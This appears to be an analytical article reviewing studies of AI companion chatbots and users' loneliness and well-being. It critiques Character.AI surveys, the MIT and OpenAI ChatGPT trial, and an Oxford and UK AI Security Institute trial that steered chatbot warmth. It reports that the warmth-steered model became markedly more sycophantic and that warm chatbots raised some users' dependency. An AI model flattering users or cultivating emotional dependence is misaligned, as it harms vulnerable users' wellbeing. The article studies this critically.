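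About 80% of the users who donated their chats presumably sought emotional and social support at some point. The preprint and Stanford HAI both report this figure as a share of donated sessions, but it is almost certainly a share of donors, because all six percentages in the preprint's list of topics correspond exactly to whole numbers of the 244 donors. For example, the 80.33% for emotional support is 196 donors, and the 68.03% for romantic role-play is 166. The finding is therefore much weaker than if 80% of conversations had been about support.

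Network size, the measure of human support, came from two questions in the Lubben scale about how many relatives and how many friends a person feels at ease with and can talk to about private matters. Scores averaged 5.73 with a standard deviation of 1.98. If the six possible answers are scored from 1 to 6, as the maximum total of 12 implies, someone one standard deviation below average has about one relative and one friend to confide in, and someone one standard deviation above has three or four of each. "Few friends" and "many friends" below refer to these two people.

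The study's measure of dose was intensity, which combined exposure and attachment. Two of its seven questions covered how many chatbots a person felt at ease with and how much time they spent with them each day. The other five covered topics such as pride in using chatbots and how much they had become part of daily life. Self-disclosure was the average of seven ratings of how comfortable people felt sharing personal matters with chatbots.

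### Few friends and companionship

Companionship users had lower well-being on all three measures. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI scored 0.47 points lower, about a third of a standard deviation, than other users of similar age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use.

Some of this gap in well-being probably existed before people started using Character.AI. People with fewer friends did not use it more intensively (coefficient 0.01), but they were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. This fits Folk and Dunn's finding that isolated adults turn to chatbots. In models that include network size, the gap between companionship users and others shrinks to 0.22 points. Those models also leave out intensity, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to network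 size. Still, network size was much more strongly associated with well-being than the reason for using a chatbot was, with well-being about half a point higher for each standard deviation increase in network size.

To test for moderation, Zhang and colleagues multiplied companionship use by each of the other traits and included the products in their regression. Higher outcome scores are better, so if companionship use were worse for people with few friends, the coefficient on its product with network size would be positive.

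| | Main reason | Own description | Donated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | −0.47 (significant) | −0.32 (significant) | −0.27 (significant) |
| Companionship × network size | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Companionship × intensity | −0.30 (significant) | 0.01 | −0.13 |
| Companionship × self-disclosure | −0.38 (significant) | −0.11 | Model did not converge |

None of the three interaction terms with network size is significant, and two are practically zero. The largest, if real, would mean that companionship users score 0.29 points lower than other users among those with few friends, and 0.15 points lower among those with many.

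The smaller group has only 133 people, so the null result's estimate of 0.07 has a standard error of roughly 0.11, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.28. At the top of that range, companionship use would be associated with clearly lower well-being among isolated people and unrelated to it among sociable people. The measure based on people's own descriptions splits the sample almost in half, so its estimate is more precise, with a plausible range of about −0.13 to 0.15. This is decent evidence against a large difference in the association between isolated and sociable users, though a small one could still exist.

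The preprint's introduction states that companionship predicted lower well-being most strongly among people with limited support. This contradicts the researchers' own figures, and the results section describes the interaction as negligible.

### Few friends and intense use

More intense use went with higher well-being, and this link was significantly stronger for people with few friends, the opposite of what the warnings suggest. The coefficients were 0.24 for intensity, 0.51 for network size and −0.11 for their product. For each standard deviation of intensity, well-being was therefore 0.35 points higher for people with few friends and 0.13 points higher for people with many. The table gives the resulting well-being scores, relative to a user who is average on both traits. Low and high intensity are one standard deviation below and above average.

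| | Low intensity | High intensity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few friends | −0.86 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| Many friends | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.26 |

Among Character.AI users with few friends, intense users have slightly below-average well-being, and light users are much worse off. Stanford HAI reports that intense use among people with smaller networks was correlated with poor well-being, but these intense users are below average because they have few friends.

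Zhang and colleagues interpret the product term as a sign that intense chatbot use undermines the benefits of a large social network. Having a large network is associated with well-being scores 1.24 points higher among light users and 0.80 points higher among heavy users, so the advantage is smaller with heavy use. But in the table, sociable people who use chatbots heavily score higher than sociable people who use them lightly. The advantage of having friends shrinks only because heavy use is associated with an even larger improvement among people who have few.

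It would also be hasty to recommend heavy use to lonely people. The intensity scale includes pride in using chatbots, so people who feel good about their lives may score higher because they feel better about their hobbies. Among the people who donated conversations, intensity had no significant link with well-being (−0.08). In the same team's follow-up survey, more intense use was associated with lower well-being, the opposite of the association in the first survey.

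Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, intense users were no worse off than casual ones, although the preprint also has a section headed "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". Among people who used it mainly for other reasons, each additional standard deviation of intensity went with 0.29 points more well-being. For companionship users, adding the interaction term between companionship use and intensity (−0.30) leaves a slope of −0.01. The gap between the two groups widens with intensity because well-being is higher among the more intense users in the other group.

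### Does confiding do harm, or do people in distress confide more?

The result for self-disclosure is different, because companionship users' own well-being scores are lower when they are more comfortable confiding in the chatbot. Among men who use Character.AI mainly for company, a one-standard-deviation increase in that comfort is associated with a well-being score about 0.31 points lower. Among men who use it mainly for entertainment, the same increase is associated with a score 0.07 points higher, which is not significant.

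This is a moderation result about the reason for using a chatbot, not about isolation. People with fewer friends were somewhat more willing to confide (0.11 standard deviations more for each standard deviation fewer friends). But none of these models tests whether confiding is more strongly associated with lower well-being among people with few friends. Testing this would require a three-way interaction and a far larger sample.

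Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways confiding in a chatbot might do harm. A chatbot has no experiences of its own to share in return, so a user may come to expect care that it cannot give. It may respond badly to a user in crisis, who then feels dismissed. The conversation may also delay a call to a person who could help. These explanations are all plausible, but so is the simpler one that people in distress confide more in chatbots because they have more to talk about and fewer people to tell.

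The wording of the questions favours the simpler explanation. The follow-up used a short version of the same scale, and Zhang and colleagues reproduce its statements, such as "It is easier to disclose personal information to a character chatbot." This measures how comfortable people feel confiding in a chatbot, not how much they confide. A man who fears his family's judgement could agree strongly without ever having told a chatbot anything, and his fear would lower his well-being either way.

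Of the donated conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. It is much more likely that people brought most of these troubles to the chatbot than that the chatbot caused them. Some may also be fiction, since 78% of donors wrote stories or played characters with their chatbots, and a language model could mistake a character's despair for the user's. Distress could also explain why openness matters only among companionship users. Someone playing a pirate may feel "more open" with a chatbot simply because they enjoy the game, while someone who came for company may feel that way because they have nobody else to tell.

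In the follow-up, self-disclosure at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, which counts against the idea that confiding is harmful. Confiding also did not seem to increase later use. People who were more open at the start did not later use chatbots more intensively or significantly more for companionship, and they were no more likely to still be using them. Instead, intense users became more open over time.

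This is weaker evidence against harm than it looks, because the follow-up pooled all users. In the first survey, the link between openness and well-being was close to zero for users as a whole and negative only for the roughly one in eight who mainly wanted companionship. A year-long decline confined to that group would barely change the average. The researchers could look for such a decline in the data they already have. They could also test whether people with low well-being became more willing to confide, which their published models omit.

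The negative link is also less certain than its statistical significance suggests. The interaction between companionship use and self-disclosure shrinks from −0.38 to −0.11 and is no longer significant when companionship users are identified from their own descriptions, a method that finds more than four times as many of them. Perhaps only people who use a chatbot chiefly for company are affected. But the stronger result rests on 133 people and one of several ways of dividing the sample, and it could be explained without any harm from the chatbot if distressed people confide more.

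### Older people in Guangzhou

The survey of older people in Guangzhou is the other direct test of whether human contact changes the link. Users there were less lonely than non-users, and the difference was larger among more isolated people. If the trend Chen and colleagues estimated continued, the difference would disappear at a Lubben score of about 26 out of 30, which describes a person with a great many close relatives and friends.

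Part of this pattern may come from the loneliness scale. Its minimum score is 3, and people with plenty of company are likely to score closer to that. If a chatbot made everyone somewhat less lonely, the scores of well-connected people would have less room to fall.

Companionship use was associated with less loneliness in the Guangzhou survey but with lower well-being in the Character.AI survey. Different comparison groups could produce this apparent conflict even if chatbots had no effect. In Guangzhou, Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with all other participants, including people who never used AI. Of the companionship users, 18% had no more than primary education, compared with 31% of the others, which suggests that the two groups may also have differed in ways that adjustment could not fully remove. The Character.AI survey compared companionship users with people who use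 the same product for fun, who may be an unusually contented group.

The products and the ways people used them also differ. Character.AI users can role-play with a fictional boyfriend, whereas the older people mostly had a choice of general-purpose assistants such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi. They counted as users if they had sought company, shared their day or looked for reassurance at any time in the past three months.

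The two surveys agree most closely on network size. Neither found that people with few friends fared worse than others from seeking a chatbot's company. Dependence had a sizeable link to loneliness among the Guangzhou users, whose loneliness was 0.75 points higher (0.49 to 1.01) for each point on a five-point dependence scale, after adjustment for human contact and how often they used AI. But one of the four statements on that scale is about relying on AI to calm down when upset, and lonely people may be upset more often.

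### Types of user

Some researchers look for clusters of people who are alike in many ways, rather than testing one trait at a time. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024), in *Chatbot Companionship*, used an algorithm to sort the regular users in their survey into seven groups. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, report the groups' names, which include "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Lonely Moderate", "Fulfilled Dependent" and "Socially Challenged Frequent" users.

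Liu and colleagues conclude that similar patterns of use can lead to markedly different outcomes, depending on the person. The two moderate groups, which use chatbots to a similar extent though only one is lonely, seem to be weak evidence for this. The algorithm used loneliness as one of the characteristics to form the groups, so some were bound to be lonelier than others. Sorting the same people by television viewing and loneliness would also produce both lonely and well-adjusted moderate viewers, whatever effect television has on them.

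The types are still useful as a description. They show that heavy use, loneliness and dependence do not always go together, and that some people, such as the "Fulfilled Dependent" group, can rely on a chatbot without being miserable. They don't show that a chatbot made the "Lonely Moderate" users lonely, or that it would have done less harm to the others. The formal moderator that Liu and colleagues report is social attraction, measured with a scale of how much people like a chatbot or someone close to them. This too concerns how people relate to others, not how many friends they have.

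Sahandi and Banks avoided the circularity by not using loneliness to sort people into groups. They reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom used general-purpose assistants. Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that a sample is a mixture of hidden groups with different typical scores, and estimates which group each person most likely belongs to. They used five scores: how useful people found the AI, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune with it they felt, how much they attributed feelings to it, and how much it had become part of their sense of self.

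The five profiles ranged from people who treated AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. Practical and emotional motives rose together, which fits the finding that many Character.AI users who came for other reasons also described their chatbot as a friend. People could form a deep bond with an AI without believing that it had a mind.

The closer the bond, the more people felt cared for and connected, but the profiles differed only weakly in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks take this to mean that AI meets an immediate need for closeness but doesn't remedy people's lack of human company. The first finding is not very surprising, because people who feel close to an AI will tend to report a sense of closeness. The weak difference in loneliness is more informative. If intimacy with AI usually made people much lonelier, or if only very lonely people sought it, the intimate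 group should be clearly lonelier than the others, unless a benefit to some of its members hid the harm to others. Detecting such opposing effects would require comparing isolated and sociable people within the same profile.

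## The MIT and OpenAI trial of four weeks of ChatGPT use

Surveys of chatbot users struggle to separate the effects of chatbots from differences in who chooses to use them. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a randomized trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for 28 days. Fang and colleagues describe the trial in full. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), combines the trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

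The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Some people typed to ChatGPT. Others could talk to it aloud, either in a neutral voice with a professional, emotionally distant manner or in an engaging voice with a livelier personality than ChatGPT's usual one. The modes overlapped somewhat because people assigned to a voice could still type. For the conversations, the personal group got a daily prompt such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory", the non-personal group got a daily prompt on a practical topic such as budgeting, and the open-ended group got no prompts.

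Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer. Most did little more than the minimum. Daily use averaged 5.3 minutes and ranged from 1 to about 28. In the results below, exposure means time spent using ChatGPT, which was very short for most participants.

The four outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people (on the short Lubben scale), emotional dependence and problematic use. They did not include depression or anxiety, so the trial provides direct evidence only about lonely or isolated people.

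Every group in the trial used a chatbot, which Phang and colleagues acknowledge as a shortcoming. The trial can therefore show whether one version of ChatGPT is worse than another, but not whether any version is worse than using no chatbot. After four weeks, the average participant was less lonely but also had less contact with other people. Either change could have happened without ChatGPT, because of the time of year or because people answer a questionnaire differently when they have seen it before.

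Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people at the end, so no version of ChatGPT seems to have caused large numbers of participants to quit. But those who stayed were willing to talk to ChatGPT every day for a month for $100, and people who found it upsetting may have been among those who left.

### Two versions of the results

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, participants assigned either voice ended up less lonely, less dependent on ChatGPT and with less problematic use than those who typed for the same amount of time. These advantages shrank with heavier use, especially for the neutral voice. People who talked to the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who typed for as long. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than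 open-ended ones, but less dependence and problematic use.

The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) no longer makes these claims. The researchers now report detecting no significant effects of the assigned modes or conversation types. They instead emphasize that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned.

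In June 2026, the summary on OpenAI's website still gave the older findings, linking brief use of voice to better well-being and prolonged daily use to worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues also rely on the first version's analysis. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice protects people from loneliness is citing a result that its researchers no longer put forward.

### Why comparing people who spent equal time can mislead

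Comparing people who typed for ten minutes a day with people who talked for ten minutes a day may be unfair, because participants chose how long to spend after the researchers had assigned them a mode, and the mode may have influenced their choice. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common combination was the engaging voice with open-ended conversation. If one version of ChatGPT keeps people talking, those who spend only ten minutes a day with it are not the same kind of people as those who spend ten minutes a day with another version.

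Suppose that 100 people type to a chatbot and 100 talk to it, and that neither mode affects loneliness. In each group, half the people are having a lonely month and score 3 on the loneliness scale, while the others score 2. Lonely people tend to spend longer with the chatbot, and so do people who use voice. Half of the lonely typists have long sessions, compared with a tenth of the other typists. With voice, 90% of the lonely people and half of the others do. The average loneliness scores are then:

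| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | 2.83 (30 people) | 2.64 (70 people) |
| Short sessions | 2.36 (70 people) | 2.17 (30 people) |
| Everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |

In both rows that compare people with equal session lengths, voice users are 0.19 points less lonely than typists, even though voice has no effect on their loneliness. Typists need a strong reason to keep going for a long time, usually loneliness. Voice users often have long sessions just because talking is easy, so their long sessions include many people who aren't lonely. Comparing people with equal session lengths therefore undoes the random assignment. The bottom row keeps the groups as they were assigned and correctly shows no difference.

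Both versions of the paper describe the same 981 people. This kind of bias could make voice appear beneficial after adjustment for time even if it has no overall effect. The table does not prove that this happened, but it shows why the unadjusted comparison deserves more trust.

Adjusting for usage time can also hide real harm. If an engaging voice made people lonelier by keeping them on ChatGPT for an hour instead of ten minutes, a comparison at equal usage times would not show that harm. A company deciding whether to offer such a voice needs to know its total effect, including that of any extra time people spend with it.

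### Heavy use was not randomized

The first version of the paper gives the following coefficients for daily time spent using ChatGPT. Each is the difference in the outcome associated with one standard deviation more time per day.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient in the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.034 |
| Contact with other people | 0 to 5 | −0.054 |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | 0.106 |
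| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | 0.040 |

All four coefficients point towards harm, but they are small. The one for loneliness is about 1% of the scale's length. This helps explain why Liu and colleagues, with only 404 companion chatbot users, found no direct link between use and loneliness. Dependence has the largest coefficient, as one might expect, because people who need a chatbot will also spend more time with it.

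The coefficients are probably less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The regression has 4,896 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent observations left after estimating the model, but the trial had only 981 participants. Five rows of data per person, minus nine estimated terms, would give exactly 4,896. If the analysis treated those rows as independent, its standard errors are too small, by a factor of up to 2.2 if each person's rows are nearly identical.

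A more basic problem is that the researchers randomized the mode and type of conversation but let participants in every condition choose how much time they spent. Random assignment therefore does not support the revised abstract's finding that heavy users fared worse "regardless of assigned condition," although the wording might suggest it does. The evidence is comparable to that from a good longitudinal survey, with the advantage that the researchers could estimate time from records rather than from people's memories.

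Phang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using contact with other people as an example. Participants who had less contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used ChatGPT more saw their contact with others fall (−0.217). The first correlation is too weak to explain the second. Calculated from the published correlations, the link between time spent using ChatGPT and falling contact would be −0.22 even after adjusting for contact at the start.

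That rules out one explanation based on selection, but not the more troublesome one, in which an event during the month affects both socializing and ChatGPT use. A man whose closest friend moves away in the second week might see fewer people and spend his evenings talking to ChatGPT, and adjusting for his starting score would not correct for this. Such cases are likely, since Hedrih reports that people who felt more isolated in Folk and Dunn's 12-month survey went on to use chatbots more.

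To find out what 25 minutes of use a day does to people, researchers would have to assign 25 minutes to some people who would otherwise have chosen five. The trial came closest to this if the engaging voice made people talk for longer. In that case, harm from longer use should have left the engaging-voice group worse off. The trial found no significant difference, but this is hardly reassuring. If the engaging voice had raised average time by a third of a standard deviation, the coefficient in the table implies that loneliness would have risen by only about 0.01 points, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

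### Were lonely participants more susceptible?

One of Phang and colleagues' main findings is that loneliness at the start was associated with worse outcomes at the end. In the first version of the paper, the coefficient of initial loneliness on final loneliness was 0.88, so two people who began one point apart on the scale ended up about 0.88 points apart. This shows that loneliness is persistent. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT is worse for lonely people, because the gap would be much the same if both people had spent the month without ChatGPT. The gap even narrowed slightly, as expected from regression to the mean.

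The absence of a group without a chatbot matters here too. In the regression equation for moderation, c is the difference between lonely and other people when nobody uses a chatbot, and d is the extra difference that use makes. When everyone uses one, the data reveal only the sum:

Y = (a + b) + (c + d)·trait

The trial can test whether lonely people respond differently to voice than to text, or to one type of conversation than to another. But a trial like this cannot separate c from d, however many participants it has.

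In the first version of the paper, Fang and colleagues tested whether the effects of voice and conversation type on loneliness depended on how lonely people were at the start. They compared each of the two voice modes with text, and personal and non-personal conversations with open-ended ones. None of the four effects differed significantly by initial loneliness.

These null results are more informative than the size of the trial suggests, because loneliness scores changed so little. If their spread stayed about the same over the month, 0.88 is also roughly the correlation between the first and last scores, and initial loneliness accounts for about 77% of the variation at the end, which leaves little noise to obscure a difference. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a effect of voice that differed by a tenth of a standard deviation between an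 average person and someone one standard deviation lonelier. It would probably have detected an engaging voice that was harmless to most people but made the lonely much lonelier within a month. It could have missed a smaller difference, or any harm to lonely people that was the same in all the versions.

The result for isolation was different. Participants who already had little contact with other people had less of it after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. This would worry a regulator, since people with few contacts would lose more than others. But the paper reports the interaction as +0.044 in its results table, which fits that description, and as −0.04 in its text, which would mean that sociable people lost more. Either figure is small on a scale from 0 to 5. The interaction was also exploratory. With four outcomes and four comparisons, there were 16 interactions, of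 which about one should be significant by chance.

The engaging voice seemed to help people who began with high emotional dependence or problematic use. Their scores fell significantly more than those of similar people who typed. But the researchers first measured these two outcomes at the end of the first week, after participants had used their assigned version for several days. The engaging voice could have made some people dependent while it was new, and their scores would then have fallen as the novelty wore off. That would look like a benefit even if the voice had caused the dependence.

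The trial did not test whether time spent with ChatGPT was more strongly linked to loneliness among people who were lonely at the start. That test would have been the closest check on whether the same amount of use does lonely people more harm, but it could not have shown that the use caused the harm, because participants chose how much time they spent.

### Attachment, trust and earlier use of companions

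Other traits were better predictors of worse outcomes. In the first version, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the trial than people with similar initial loneliness scores. People who trusted ChatGPT more or had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on it. The revised abstract keeps the result for trust and adds social attraction, meaning how much people liked the chatbot as they might like a person. Both were associated with more dependence and more problematic use.

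The result for attachment is difficult to interpret because the trial had no comparison group of people who didn't use a chatbot, and people who attach strongly to others may become lonelier over any given month whether or not they use one. The missing comparison group is less of a problem for dependence. People who never use a chatbot can hardly be dependent on one, so a difference in dependence between trusting and wary users reflects how they respond to using it.

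Even so, trust need not cause dependence. A woman who relies on ChatGPT to calm her down will probably say she trusts it, and someone who enjoyed companion chatbots before the trial may already have had the habit. Trust and earlier chatbot use could still help a company find the users most likely to become dependent. Those users may not be the loneliest, which is a reason not to use loneliness as a proxy for every kind of risk.

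### The heaviest emotional users of ChatGPT

Using ChatGPT for five minutes a day on an assigned topic doesn't closely resemble how its most devoted users behave, so Phang and colleagues also studied people who chose to use its Advanced Voice Mode in late 2024. They classed anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on any day as a "power user", followed these users for the rest of the study, and compared them with a random sample of voice users.

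To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A language model looked for 25 emotional cues in more than 3 million of them and recorded only whether each cue was present. The cues covered both the user's behavior, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and ChatGPT's, such as calling the user by a pet name. A language model can misread a conversation, so Phang and colleagues treat the results as a guide to broad patterns rather than a precise record of individual conversations.

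Power users' conversations contained more of every cue, and some cues were more than twice as common as in the random sample. But even among the roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, emotional use was concentrated in a small minority. For most cues, the majority of these users almost never triggered them. Among the top tenth of users, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Because the researchers had selected power users for extreme use, these results are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is among ChatGPT users in general.

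An average over all users could therefore hide serious harm to a few. If a chatbot made 1% of users lonelier by a full point and did not affect the rest, the average would rise by 0.01 points. No trial of 981 people could detect so small a rise, and fewer than ten of its participants would be affected. For this reason, Phang and colleagues recommend studying the heaviest users directly.

Among power users who were active on at least 14 days, most cues of emotional use stayed level or became less frequent over time, but a small group of users showed a clear increase. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged this increase or something had changed in these users' lives.

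When the trial assigned modes at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional conversations than text. ChatGPT's own replies showed more emotional cues in text than in either voice. In ordinary use, however, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it aloud. If so, the difference in ordinary use was largely a selection effect, and the difference between heavy and light users could be one too.

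Lonelier participants in the trial also had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Two people can each use it for ten minutes a day, one asking for recipes and the other talking about being lonely. If a comparison adjusts only for time spent, any difference in their outcomes could come from what they talked about rather than from how susceptible they were.

The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users, and only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Those who did had more emotional conversations, which suggests that the automated cues have some validity. However, the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people who used voice most. The conversation records do not measure how lonely people were before they began using ChatGPT, so they cannot show whether the heaviest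 emotional users were already unusually lonely or were harmed by their use.

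## The UK trial of friendlier and colder chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by a team from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team built a way to vary a chatbot's warmth in five steps and measured how this affected the people who talked to it. The MIT and OpenAI researchers had given some participants a livelier voice to talk to, but they could not finely control how friendly ChatGPT was. In the UK trial, "dose" means the strength of the chatbot's warmth, whereas in the ChatGPT trial it meant minutes of use.

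The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, who were asked to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. Another 1,506 people took part in a second, single-session trial, and 1,303 of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

In both trials, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a level of warmth and a type of topic. The emotional group chose from a menu of 25 topics in health, careers and relationships. The political group chose from 25 issues in British politics, such as reform of the health service, and the chatbot argued for one side. The researchers also randomly gave half of the chatbots a memory, made up of summaries of earlier conversations. People in the month-long trial clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most outcomes and no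 detectable effect on mental health.

### How a steering vector sets warmth

Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model whose internal workings researchers can alter. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model's replies in a chosen direction:

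new activations = old activations + λ·v

Here v is the steering vector, and λ (lambda) sets its strength and direction. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 the researchers add the vector, which makes the replies warmer, and at −1 they subtract it, which makes the replies colder and more formal.

To find the vector v, the team assembled thousands of examples, each pairing a user's message with one warm reply and one distant reply. The warm replies included jokes, claims to have feelings or life experience, and signs of personal interest in the user. Training adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the distant ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The trials used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about equally coherent.

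The trial steered chatbots to be friendly or cold instead of instructing them, because participants can undo an instruction. In simulated conversations, a user's request for less friendliness lowered the warmth of instructed chatbots by about four points on a ten-point scale, but changed that of strongly steered models by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model was as easy to change as the instructed ones, so the main comparisons exclude it and are between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

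The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore also had a more agreeable one, so the trial can't show whether they became attached to its affection or to its agreement.

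### Moderate warmth has the strongest effect

The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold chatbots over the month. All of the ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How likeable the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance on it | 2.7 |
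| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

These averages don't show that likeability, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the most extreme version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human, and suggest that a chatbot puts people off if it shows too much emotion or claims a life it has not had. Because the trial tested only five values of λ, the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

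A dose of 0.5 is also not far from the warmth of commercial models. Kirk and colleagues sent the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the warmth of the replies from 0 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). The median model from 2025 was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.27 (0.21 to 0.39), between the unsteered model and the peak. The trend is based on single replies and ends in 2025. If it continued for a while after that, it would have brought ordinary assistants closer to the dose that produced the most attachment.

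After the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. About half of this change came from falling ratings of the warm chatbots (0.17 points per session), and the rest from rising ratings of the cold ones (0.19 points per session). The warm chatbots also left people in a slightly better mood than the cold ones (2.5 points), but this benefit shrank over the month as well.

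Developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues argue that these ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

### Liking less and wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to have more). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this split. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot each day. They measured wanting by separation distress, based on how strongly people agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

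Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, which makes it hard to interpret. On the first three Fridays, "finished" meant a weekend break, but on the fourth it meant losing the chatbot for good, along with a paid daily routine that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. That loss could have made distress jump even if nobody had grown more attached since the first week. The difference between warm and cold chatbots is more reliable because both groups faced the same ending.

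Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. Those who did had much higher separation distress than those who left at once (65.6 versus 35.9), which suggests that the Friday question measured something real. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but many participants also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, so the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant.

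The researchers then estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. They call falling liking combined with rising wanting a dependency profile.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% (dependency profile) | 18.1% |

The 23% of participants who fit the dependency profile, in which wanting rose while liking fell, is a smaller share than chance would produce. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% would have shown both. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together, as they normally do, and the profile isn't by itself evidence of a distinct group in whom wanting had become separate from liking.

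The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the profile. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a warm chatbot fitted the profile, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. The figure was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. It was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither, which implies risks of about 27% and 18%.

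The first of these numbers is very uncertain. Given the group sizes, the 95% interval for the difference in risk is about zero to 9 percentage points, so the number needed to harm could be 12 or in the hundreds. The evidence for the combination is stronger, and its number needed to harm is plausibly between about 7 and 30.

It is doubtful whether the profile counts as harm. About 18% of the people who debated government policy with a cold chatbot fitted it, and probably few of them were dependent in the ordinary sense. The classification uses only the direction of change. A woman whose rating of the chatbot fell from 80 to 78 while her sadness on Fridays rose from 10 to 14 would have a dependency profile, but a man who began the month very attached and stayed that way might not. Warm chatbots also started with higher ratings and lost some of their novelty, so more of their users were bound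 to show the fall in ratings that is half of the definition. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens.

The researchers were concerned because the attachment brought no visible benefit. Interest in seeking AI companionship in future rose by 5.8 points (3.2 to 8.5) among people with warm chatbots and by 7.5 points (5.2 to 9.9) among people with emotional topics. If they act on this interest and spend evenings with a chatbot that they enjoy less and less, whether anyone is harmed depends largely on whether they give up time with friends or time watching television, which the profile doesn't measure. The profile is better understood as a possible early sign of emotional dependence than as an injury that 1 in 11 people suffer.

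### Emotional and social health after a month

Participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. Because the answers overlapped a good deal, Kirk and colleagues combined them into two scores. The emotional health score mainly reflects depression, anxiety and well-being, and the social health score mainly reflects loneliness and contact with others.

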